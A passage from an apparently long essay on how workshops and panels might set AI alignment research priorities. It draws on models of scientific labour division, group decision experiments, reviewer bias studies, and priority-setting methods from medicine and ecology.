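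Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule is the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that the rule allocates researchers efficiently, because people weigh an approach's chance of success against the credit they can expect if it succeeds. More of them join the promising programmes, but not everyone does. The rule works best when a second success brings society little further benefit, as in a search for the structure of one molecule. It suits alignment less well where developers would want two independent safeguards, since the team that finishes second has also produced something useful.

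Other philosophers doubt that the rule works so well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* reports Felipe Romero's objection that the benefits disappear when results don't always replicate, because the rule gives researchers little reason to check one another's findings. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) point out that credit depends on whom other scientists have heard of. James Sakoda published a computational model of segregation one issue before Thomas Schelling did, in the same journal, but the standard model is named after Schelling. Rubin and Schneider argue that such patterns disadvantage poorly connected researchers and can make the division of labour less than optimal. Strevens himself discussed ways the rule can fail in a later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013).

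A published shortlist could make crowding worse, because a topic that a well-known panel calls a priority is likely to become popular. *A theory of citations* (Olszewski, 2018) shows in a model that researchers who want as many citations as possible put too much effort into popular topics.

Self-interest also fails when an approach needs a critical mass, and here a meeting can help. On the S-shaped curve described earlier, suppose five people are enough for either approach. If all ten researchers are on A, each has a 6% chance of the prize. A lone researcher who left for B would have about 4%, so nobody leaves. If two moved together, each would have 7% (on Kitcher's assumption that only one approach can work), and others would then have a reason to follow. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can bring about such a move, because their students go with them. A workshop could do the same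 if it brought together several people who would each take up a neglected question provided the others did, and their agreement would make the field more diverse.

### Whether a well-connected field settles too early

The researchers in Kitcher's model know the odds from the start, but real researchers learn how good an approach is by trying it and watching colleagues try it. Zollman (2007) simulated that kind of learning and found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

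The model can be described as doctors choosing between two drugs. They all know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and prescribes it whenever that belief is above one half. In each round, a doctor treats 1,000 patients, sees the results of the colleagues they are in contact with, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

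With a difference that small, a batch of 1,000 patients on the new drug produces fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. If all the doctors see one another's results, a run of such unlucky batches can persuade everyone to return to the old drug. Nobody then collects more data on the new one, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, the bad results spread slowly, and someone is more likely to still be prescribing the new drug when better results come in. Doctors in a ring find the right answer more often, but take longer.

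In Zollman's 2010 simulations, the doctors could consider any success rate for each drug, instead of just two possible rates for the new one, and the pattern was the same. Diversity also lasted longer when the doctors began with opinions that were hard to shift. But a community that was poorly connected and very stubborn often failed to agree, even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that diversity is valuable for a time and then becomes a burden. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that the mechanisms that create diversity can do harm when a field is slow to agree on a theory that works.

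This may worry conveners less when the better option is easier to identify or the community is larger. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the 2007 model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time. It vanished at 52.5%, where only about one batch in twenty is misleading. The advantage also shrank as the community grew. Even with the original tiny difference between drugs, a hundred fully connected doctors found the better one in 99.12% of runs. A hundred in a ring found it every time, but needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

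Limiting communication helps only when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are almost equally good. Alignment may meet some of those conditions, since many of its questions have only a handful of specialists and few decisive experiments. But when two options are almost equally good, choosing the worse one does little harm per use. Rosenstock and colleagues add that there are better remedies than hiding results, such as continuing to test an option that looks slightly worse, or requiring a certain amount of evidence before the field drops one.

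The main historical illustration has not held up well either. Zollman cited research on peptic ulcers. In 1954, a large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach. On the usual account, doctors then abandoned the correct theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and did not return to it for decades. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) found that only four of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, so the theory had lost nearly all its support before he published. They also argue that other historical examples will be hard to find, partly because a widely read result attracts critics as well as followers.

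These models are a weak argument against meetings where researchers exchange findings, but they apply better to a shortlist that redirects money. In Zollman's model, the doctors' error becomes permanent only once they have all stopped using the new drug. A field's error can become permanent in the same way if every funder drops the questions left off the list, because nobody then produces the evidence that might have corrected the ranking. Keeping some money for unlisted questions reduces that risk without restricting communication between researchers.

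### What a meeting might agree on

Participants could agree on which question is best, on a varied set of questions, or on a description of their disagreement. These are very different cases in the models.

There is no harm in researchers agreeing on which question is best, but the whole field should work on that question only if it needs nearly everyone, the alternatives would mostly fail whenever it fails, or the alternatives are close to hopeless. It is hard to think of an alignment question that needs every researcher in the field, so agreeing to work on a single question makes more sense within one laboratory or grant programme. Kitcher points out that a community may want some people to pursue an idea even when everyone reasonably considers it inferior. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit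 kept working on continental drift, which turned out to be right.

The portfolio argument supports agreeing to spread effort across several questions, provided that each extra researcher adds less than the one before and the questions don't all depend on the same premise. The agreement has to include how much each question receives, which a ranked list leaves out. If ten funders separately back the top item on the same ranking, it receives ten grants and the other items receive none. Rough shares would be enough, since the table above shows little difference between five, six and seven researchers on A. If a question needs a critical mass of researchers, the participants should also agree on the minimum number needed to start.

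A description of the disagreement is most useful when people can't agree on how likely each approach is to succeed. Researchers with different views already work on different approaches, and persuading them at a meeting to adopt one view could lose that diversity for little gain. A good description also records which premises each approach relies on, so that organisers can tell whether the approaches really differ or all depend on the same premises. Later attempts to map disagreement in alignment have pursued this aim. But a description doesn't commit anyone to anything, so it can't by itself assemble a team for a problem that needs one.

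### How a deadline changes the answer

A deadline generally favours concentration. Suppose a researcher with half the time does half the work. In the diminishing-returns example, putting all ten researchers on A would then achieve 0.50 and splitting them six–four would achieve 0.52, so spreading is still better, but by much less than before. With a quarter of the time, concentrating is better, at 0.35 to 0.34. The change is sharper when an approach needs a critical mass of people. An approach that five people could complete in the full time needs ten in half the time, so the best plan switches from five on each approach to all ten on A.

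Kitcher's model of rival theories adds the value of acting early. Suppose exactly one of two theories is true, the first with probability q₁ and the second with probability q₂. If everyone commits to the first, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false, so the expected gain is (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If the community divides, it has a probability p of settling the dispute, which is worth a smaller amount, u₂, and otherwise it neither gains nor loses. Dividing is better when pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, p = 0.6, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.5, the expected gain is 0.30 from dividing and 0.10 from committing. If the answer would come too late for developers to make much use of it, u₂ might fall to 0.1. The expected gain from dividing would then be 0.06, and committing would be better.

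A short deadline also has an effect in the other direction. A field with twenty years can try A first and turn to B if A fails, but a field with two years may have no time for a second attempt, so it has to start any backup immediately. Which effect is larger depends on how long the approaches take and how many people they need. Two experts could therefore agree on all the probabilities but want different lists because one expects dangerous systems in two years and the other in twenty. Organisers should ask for that date along with the ratings, or give everyone the same date to assume.

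## Experiments on groups and on reviewers of research

Organisers can't test which kind of meeting ranks alignment questions best, because nobody has a correct ranking to compare the results with. But psychologists have used tasks they could score to test how people collect ideas, discuss options and revise estimates, and other researchers have studied how scientists rate proposals. Most participants in the group experiments were students or people recruited online, and many had 15 minutes or less, so the results apply more directly to one session of a workshop than to two days among colleagues.

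### Collecting ideas aloud or in writing

In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested the claim a year later. Their participants brainstormed for 12 minutes, some in groups of four and others alone. The researchers then pooled the ideas of those who had worked alone in sets of four, called nominal groups, counting duplicates once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the four that found no difference all used groups of two.

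Diehl and Stroebe wanted to know why. People in a group might leave the work to others or keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. They might also lose ideas while waiting to speak, which is known as production blocking.

To test the first explanation, they asked 48 schoolboys for ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers, and told half the boys that their individual output would be compared. These boys produced more ideas, but the gap between real and nominal groups remained. With individual assessment, four boys working alone produced 84 different ideas on average, of which 13 were good, judged by originality and feasibility. A real group of four produced 32, of which 3 were good.

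Fear of judgement also reduced the number of ideas. University students working alone had about 46 ideas on economic growth when nobody was evaluating them, but only 29 when they believed judges were listening behind a mirror. Yet when Diehl and Stroebe introduced the same threat into both group and individual sessions, the gap between groups and individuals did not shrink significantly.

The last experiment tested blocking directly. Sixty students, in sets of four, suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member of their set was speaking. Some of these students had to wait until the lights were off before speaking, while others could ignore the lights.

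| Condition | Had to wait to speak | Heard the others | Ideas per set of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | yes | yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms with earphones | yes | yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, no earphones | yes | no | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | no | no | 102.7 |
| Working alone | no | no | 106.0 |

Having to wait cut output by about half, whether or not people could hear one another. Each figure is an average of only three sets, but the difference is large. Talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups, so a shortage of speaking time doesn't explain the loss. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so someone waiting to speak can't develop new ones. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, combined earlier research and found losses in quality as well as quantity.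 The losses were greater in larger groups, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them down.

This is a good reason to begin a workshop with silent writing, or to collect written questions before anyone travels. Conversation may still improve a question once somebody has written it down. A student can suggest a way to reduce unemployment in one sentence, but a researcher drafting an open question may need a colleague who knows what others have tried. The schoolboys who worked alone had more good ideas because they had more ideas in total, and their ideas were no better on average.

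Participants may not notice the loss. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl concluded that even the best remedies for blocking only raised people in groups to the level they would have reached alone. They attributed the lasting belief in group sessions to an illusion of effectiveness. Asking participants on a feedback form whether a brainstorming session felt productive is therefore a poor way to judge whether it was.

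Choosing among ideas can introduce another bias. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reports that people asked to pick the best ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. If a breakout group puts forward only its favourites, and the whole panel then rates those for tractability, feasibility may count twice. Organisers can avoid this by sending every distinct question to the rating stage.

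### Discussing what everyone already knows

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether discussion brings out evidence that only one or two people have. Students met in groups of four to choose between three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two candidates had four of each.

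In 18 groups, every member read all the information, and 83% of these groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of its good ones. Each member had a different pair, so the four together still had all the information, and the experimenters had warned them that their colleagues might have different information. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

Discussion tended to reinforce the mistake. Where the divided information favoured candidate B, 61% of individuals preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Each of the seven groups that chose A despite the divided information included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

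Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of four, a fact that all of them know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact that only one person knows will come up 30% of the time. In a meeting of 14, a fact that everyone knows will come up 99% of the time, while the chance for a fact that only one person knows is still 30%. Stasser and Titus argued that people also favour facts that support the option they already prefer.

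Later experiments found the same shared-information bias. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for choosing the best option, but their groups still did worse than if they had guessed. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of these tasks, which psychologists call hidden profiles because no member can identify the best option alone. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024). Larger groups talked for longer, but spent a greater proportion of their discussion on shared information.

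These experiments are closer to an alignment workshop than they may seem. Stasser and Titus pointed out that there is no correct choice of student president, and by the "best" candidate they meant only the one favoured by the information the group had between them. A panel can fail in the same way even if nobody knows the right ranking. Suppose everybody at a workshop knows of the same two published successes for a method, and three participants each know of a different unpublished failure. If nobody mentions the failures, the panel may rate the method as highly tractable even though its members know of more failures than successes.

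Organisers can check for this by asking each participant beforehand for one piece of evidence that the others probably lack, then counting how many of these pieces come up in discussion. But they shouldn't expect a failure rate like the experiment's. Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that most of what people held privately pointed towards A. At a real workshop, private evidence may point in several directions and partly cancel out.

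### Whether a facilitator helps

Persuading people to share what they know may not be enough for them to reach the best decision. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave participants partial information about job candidates and then a written discussion that contained everyone's facts. Participants whose own information had favored another candidate still hardly ever found the best one, because they gave more credit to facts that agreed with their first preference.

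A much larger experiment had a similar result. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups. Each group of five spent ten minutes choosing a city to host a sporting event, and each member's information favoured the same wrong city. Some groups had no help, some saw a message asking them to share what they knew, and others had a human or AI facilitator with no information about the cities.

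With the AI facilitator, which ran on the older model GPT-4o, every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups, compared with 39% of groups without help. But only 23% of the AI-assisted groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without help, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 21% of those that saw the message. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the AI-assisted groups had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly, so the facts often came up without changing the decision. The human facilitators were ordinary participants with brief instructions, and nearly a quarter of them never addressed anyone directly, so the experiment shows little about what a trained facilitator can do.

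A more recent experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), was more encouraging. In it, 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a university post. An AI facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The share of groups that agreed on the best candidate was 32.6% without the facilitator and 56.5% with it. Whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately made no difference to accuracy.

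The task was easier in one important respect, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate and so no group began with everyone supporting the same wrong one. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were more likely to vote unanimously, so some of their improvement may have come from agreeing more readily. Agreeing more readily isn't a benefit in itself when a panel's question has no right answer, and Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help with such a question.

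*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with devil's advocates made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. That conflict may outweigh the benefit when the same people have to sign a joint document the next day. An organiser could instead ask participants to write the strongest case against their own favourite question, so that nobody has to attack a colleague's work.

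How organisers describe the task may also matter. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave groups a murder mystery and told some that they had enough evidence to identify the culprit and others that they did not. When important clues were divided between members, the groups that believed the case was solvable were more likely to solve it. People choosing research priorities know they can't settle the matter, which may make them less inclined to search for missing evidence. Organisers could replace part of the general discussion with narrower factual questions, such as whether anyone has seen a method work on a large model.

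### Rating in rounds

There is more direct evidence about the accuracy of the Delphi method, which avoids open discussion. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining judgements. Delphi did better than the average of a single round of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, it did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two.

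The case against ordinary meetings is weaker than it sounds. If two methods were equally good and the studies were independent, a given one would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1% of the time, but at least five of six about 11% of the time. Counting wins also ignores the size of the difference and the quality of each study.

Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Writing ideas alone and voting in private may therefore work as well as a full Delphi study for people who are already in one building for two days.

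Much of this evidence comes from simplified laboratory versions of the Delphi technique. Rowe (2001) warned that these often depart from the ideal in who is on the panel and what feedback they get, so it is uncertain how far the results generalise. An expert panel that exchanges detailed reasons could do better than students who see only an average, but few studies have checked. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* says that validation studies are few and that many of them omit important details of their methods.

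*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of an anonymous procedure similar to Delphi. Group accuracy depended heavily on whether a question was tricky, meaning that people were likely to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who admitted they were undecided. An alignment panel can't tell in advance which of its questions are tricky, but it can include a "don't know" option. Without one, a specialist in agent foundations who knows little about backdoors may give that topic a middling score and then feel some need to defend it.

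In panels of this kind, including Slattery's 2026 study of AI risks, organisers can see how far the ratings converge but not whether the result is correct.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Experiments on factual estimates show why convergence is weak evidence of accuracy. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as crime figures over five rounds. Between rounds, some saw the other participants' answers or their average, and others saw neither. Seeing other answers made the estimates more alike without making the group more accurate, yet participants became more confident.

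Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence can make a group's average estimate more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online and randomly assigned them to control groups, decentralised networks in which everyone had the same number of contacts, or centralised networks in which one person was in contact with everyone else. People in both kinds of network saw their contacts' average answer and could revise their own. The group average became more accurate in decentralised networks, where people whose first estimates were close to the truth tended to revise less. In centralised networks, it moved towards the central person's estimate, whether or not that person was right.

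Suppose that the true value is 100 and that five people begin with estimates of 90, 110, 150, 180 and 220. The result of one round of revision depends on who moves and whom they listen to:

| What happens | Estimates afterwards | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody revises | 90, 110, 150, 180, 220 | 150 | 130 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 120, 130, 150, 165, 185 | 150 | 65 |
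| The two most accurate people stay put and the rest move halfway to the average | 90, 110, 150, 165, 185 | 140 | 95 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person at 220 | 155, 165, 185, 200, 220 | 185 | 65 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person at 90 | 90, 100, 120, 135, 155 | 120 | 65 |

Three of these groups end with the same gap of 65, but their averages are 120, 150 and 185. An observer who didn't know the true value couldn't tell from the amount of agreement which group had improved.

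Who is connected to whom does not fully explain the conflict between the two experiments. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a central person depends on how the first estimates are distributed, so the same network can help with one question and do harm with another. Organisers of an alignment panel don't know how the first ratings are distributed around the truth, so they can't predict whether a central person will help or do harm.

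The favourable result also depends on accurate people being less likely to change their estimates. That is plausible for factual questions, because someone who knows roughly how many calories are in a meal has reason to be confident. In alignment, a person may refuse to change a rating because they have good evidence, or because they have spent ten years on the topic. Asking people who keep an outlying score to explain it in writing would help the others judge which reason applies. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments, so arguments are not clearly better than statistics. They are useful to an alignment panel because readers can examine an argument even when nobody can check the score.

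When a well-known speaker opens a plenary session with a personal top five, the group becomes something like a centralised network. Having participants rate the questions privately first, mixing the membership of small groups, and keeping feedback anonymous reduce that speaker's influence.

### Experts judging research proposals

Experts who judge research resemble an alignment panel more closely than students who estimate calories do. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a leading medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators and hid the applicants' names. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field and to highly novel ones. Random assignment matters because the organisers of an ordinary competition may send the strangest proposals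 to the strictest reviewers, which would also lower those proposals' scores.

The evaluators may have been right. They may have noticed flaws in familiar work that others missed, and many highly novel proposals may have been less likely to succeed. But the pattern would affect a shortlist even if each evaluator were reasonable, because a topic with many specialists on the panel would face more harsh judges than a topic with none.

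Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found the opposite bias, with reviewers favouring proposals in their own area. Li studied review committees at the US National Institutes of Health, using citations to identify applicants whose work was close to a committee member's. She compared applicants whose work was close to a permanent member's with those whose work was close to a temporary member's, because permanent members have more influence. Reviewers were also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones in their own area. The benefit of this expertise slightly outweighed the harm from the bias, so barring reviewers from judging work close to their own could have made funding decisions worse.

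Differences between the two studies could explain their opposite results. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by subject and hid applicants' names, whereas Li's reviewers knew who had applied and sat on committees that discussed the proposals. An alignment workshop is more like Li's setting, since participants usually know who works on what. But alignment organisers can't tell whether expertise outweighs bias in their own panel, because they have no record like the later publications and citations that Li compared with the committees' decisions.

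Because the bias can go either way, it would be better to record each rater's field and publish the ranking with and without own-field ratings than to subtract a fixed amount from everyone's rating of their own topic. If a topic falls from second place to ninth when its specialists' ratings are left out, readers know that its position depends on those ratings, but they still have to decide whether the specialists know more than the other raters or simply favor their own topic.

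The evidence on novelty is also mixed. In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. The most novel fifth, judged by unusual combinations of references, were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Unlike the grant competition, this study wasn't a randomised experiment, and it covered manuscripts, which already report results, rather than proposals. Novelty may count against an idea mainly when nobody can yet show that it works. Open questions are at that stage by definition, so the results on proposals are probably the better guide.

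*Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement between reviewers on the applications' quality. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. However, all 25 applications had eventually received funding, and it is harder to agree on the order of good proposals than to separate good ones from bad. Researchers choosing a shortlist face the same difficulty near the cut-off, where the items are usually all respectable.

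There is similar evidence from machine learning, where many alignment researchers publish. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed more often on which papers to reject. A panel may likewise be more reliable at removing weak questions than at ranking strong ones.

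Averaging many ratings reduces this noise. If any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.2 across proposals, the average scores of two separate panels of 14 would have a correlation of about 0.78. With a correlation of 0.05 between reviewers, it would be 0.42. Organisers can check how stable their ranking is, even without knowing the right answer, by repeatedly splitting their raters into random halves and comparing the two top tens. If the lists differ widely, inviting different people would probably have produced a different shortlist. Matching lists show that the ranking is stable, but both halves could still share the same mistake.

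Reviewers differ in how willing they are to change a score after seeing other people's scores. In *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues (2019) asked 277 medical school faculty members to evaluate 47 research proposals, then showed them invented scores attributed to anonymous reviewers and let them revise their own. Women revised their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited researchers revised theirs 24% less often than others. Because the scores were invented, the highly cited researchers lost no real information by ignoring them. In a real panel, however, a second round of scoring would shift the result towards the views of those who revise least. These differences appeared even though the reviewers never met or knew who the others were, and they may well be larger in a meeting where everyone can see who is speaking.

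Evaluators also rarely raised very low scores. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied this across two grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. Evaluators lowered their scores by more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. This works against proposals that divide opinion. Suppose one proposal gets four 6s and another gets two 9s and two 3s, so both average 6. If the second proposal's reviewers drop two points after seeing lower scores but rise only one after seeing higher scores, its ratings become 7, 7, 4 and 4, and its average falls to 5.5 while the first proposal's stays at 6.

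An alignment panel with rival research agendas will have many questions of the second kind, so a second round could push them off the shortlist even if nobody has offered a new argument against them. Organisers can list the questions that dropped off between rounds, with the reasons people gave for lowering their scores, and let the panel reconsider any that dropped off without a stated reason.

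## Two decades of priority-setting in medicine and ecology

Medical researchers and ecologists have been drawing up lists of research priorities for about twenty years, and some have later checked what became of them. These exercises involve working scientists, patients and funders, but they rarely have a control group, which limits what we can learn from them.

Sachiyo Yoshida of the World Health Organization reviewed 165 priority-setting exercises in health research published between 2001 and 2014. According to *Ethics and health research priority setting*, 26% of them used the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, 24% used Delphi and 8% used the James Lind Alliance method. Ecologists use a different format, the "100 questions" workshop.

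### Scoring against fixed criteria: the CHNRI method

In the CHNRI method, experts score research ideas separately, without needing to meet. A small core group first decides which population, places and period to cover. For *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, a core group of seven chose low- and middle-income countries over the next ten years. It asked 348 experts for three to five ideas each, and 74 replied. The organisers then compile the ideas into one list and send it to the scorers with a set of criteria.

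Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, describe an exercise on newborn health in which 91 experts scored 205 ideas. For each idea, the experts answered five questions:

- Could researchers answer it ethically?
- Could the answer lead to an effective treatment or programme?
- Could health services deliver the result, and would people accept it?
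- Could it substantially improve newborn health?
- Could it reach the most vulnerable groups?

Experts answered 1 for yes, 0 for no, or 0.5 if they knew the subject but were undecided. Those who did not know enough left a blank, which did not affect the average. If 40 experts say yes, 20 are undecided, 20 say no and 11 leave a blank, the idea scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5 out of 100. The overall score is the average across the criteria. A complete ballot had 1,025 answers, which is a lot for a busy specialist.

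The organisers can also ask outsiders, such as patients or health officials, how much each criterion should count. This lets the outsiders influence the ranking without judging technical proposals. Suppose idea A scores 90, 80, 80, 40 and 50 on the five criteria, and idea B scores 70, 70, 60, 70 and 65. With equal weights, A averages 68 and B averages 67. If the outsiders double the weight of the fourth criterion, the improvement in health, B ranks first with 67.5 to A's 63.3.

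The overall score is an average of five criteria, so being unanswerable lowers a question's score by at most 20 points out of 100. Organisers could set a minimum score for answerability and drop any question below it.

### How many experts a stable ranking needs

Critics of CHNRI exercises often object that other experts would have produced a different ranking. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with the newborn ballots. They drew 1,000 random panels of each size, ranging from 15 to 90 experts, from the original 91, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. They compared each panel's top 20 ideas with the full group's.

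Panels of 15 typically shared 12 of their top 20 ideas with the full group, compared with about two expected by chance. Panels of 55 shared 15, and panels of 90 shared 16. The median rank correlation across all 205 ideas reached 0.95 with 45 experts. Yoshida and colleagues concluded that 45 to 55 experts are enough for a reproducible result.

That figure has become a rule of thumb. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, which had 42 scorers, cited simulations of this kind as a reason to consider its ranking stable. But the figure comes from one set of ballots, and Yoshida and colleagues arbitrarily chose 15 shared ideas out of 20 as their standard of stability, which lets a quarter of the top 20 change. Two new panels of 55 would probably share fewer than 15 ideas, because each would differ from the full group's ranking in its own way.

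The choice of experts made a bigger difference. The 61 researchers and the 30 other participants, who included policy-makers and health practitioners, shared only 10 of their top 20 ideas. The 53 experts in high-income countries and the 38 in poorer ones shared eight. Some of this is sampling noise, but Yoshida and colleagues judged that the split by country probably reflected a real difference of opinion. Experts in poorer countries also gave higher scores, with a median of 54 for potential impact, against 32 in high-income countries. Higher scores alone would not change a subgroup's own ranking, but in a mixed panel they could raise the rank of an idea that the stricter experts did not score.

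The subgroups agreed much more about the highest-ranked ideas. All five of the full panel's favourites were in the top nine of every subgroup. A panel can therefore have more confidence in a top five than in a top 20, and organisers can check this by publishing a separate ranking for each subgroup. Agreement between subgroups does not show whether the favourites were good choices.

### From patients' concerns to a top ten: the James Lind Alliance

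The James Lind Alliance is a British non-profit initiative that helps patients, carers and clinicians choose research priorities together. Its founders believed that researchers and drug companies had too much control over the agenda. It has supported more than two hundred partnerships, most of them about a single condition or type of care.

*Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes one priority-setting exercise from start to finish. A steering group of patient representatives, clinicians and observers from research funders set the scope. In the first survey, 1,032 people said what future research should address, and the team identified 2,052 suggestions in their answers. People who were only researchers could not take part. The team discarded 418 suggestions and condensed the rest into 79 questions. It then checked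 these against 292 systematic reviews, which are structured summaries of all the studies on a topic, and found no full answer to any of them.

In a second survey, 626 people rated each question from very low to very high priority, with a "don't know" option. The organisers took the 20 questions that people with personal experience rated highest and the 20 that professionals rated highest. The two sets had 16 questions in common, so the shortlist had 24. This rule prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one at this stage.

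Twenty people then met for a day to rank the 24 questions. Eleven were professionals, five were carers and four were bereaved; nobody at the workshop was living with a life-limiting illness. The Alliance uses an adapted nominal group technique. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) explains it in detail. Small groups rank the questions with a neutral facilitator, and the organisers combine the groups' rankings. Participants then move to different groups and rank the questions again, starting from the combined order, for up to three rounds.

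The workshop changed the ranking a great deal. Adequate pain relief came first in the survey of 626 people but 22nd out of 24 at the workshop. In the survey, professionals ranked the needs of people with several health conditions 20th and people with personal experience ranked them 33rd, but workshop participants ranked them fifth. The participants may have heard good arguments for these changes, or the twenty of them may simply have had different views from the 626 people surveyed. Readers can't see such changes in a list that shows only the final order. An advisory group of people with personal experience pressed the team to promote all 24 questions instead of the usual ten, so that pain relief would stay on the list.

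The finished items were also very broad. The top one is about how people with dementia experience the end of life and how care can better meet their needs. Hudson and colleagues call their priorities broad themes rather than discrete research questions. Somebody still has to turn each theme into a question a researcher could start on, and that person has considerable freedom to decide what the theme means.

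### Sorting by repeated votes: the "100 questions" workshops

The ecologist William Sutherland of Cambridge ran the first of these workshops in 2005, to find the 100 ecological questions of most interest to policy-makers. Future Earth's *Any questions?* (2014) describes how the organisers sifted more than 1,000 candidate questions before a few dozen people reduced them over several rounds of discussion and voting. Scientists could explain what a question meant, but only the policy-makers, who would use the answers, could vote.

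*Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues in science* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the approach after it had spread to other fields. Organisers issue an open call for questions, and participants usually vote on them before they meet. At the workshop, parallel groups each discuss, rewrite and cut the questions on one theme, and the groups then settle the final list together. For the 2013 centenary of the British Ecological Society, 388 people submitted 754 questions on pure ecology, which participants reduced to 100 during and after a two-day workshop.

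Participants split into parallel groups by theme can discuss hundreds of questions in two days, but nobody hears every argument. If ten groups may each keep ten questions, a group with 20 excellent ones has to drop half while another group keeps mediocre ones. A final session can correct this by weighing the best questions each group rejected against the weakest ones the other groups kept.

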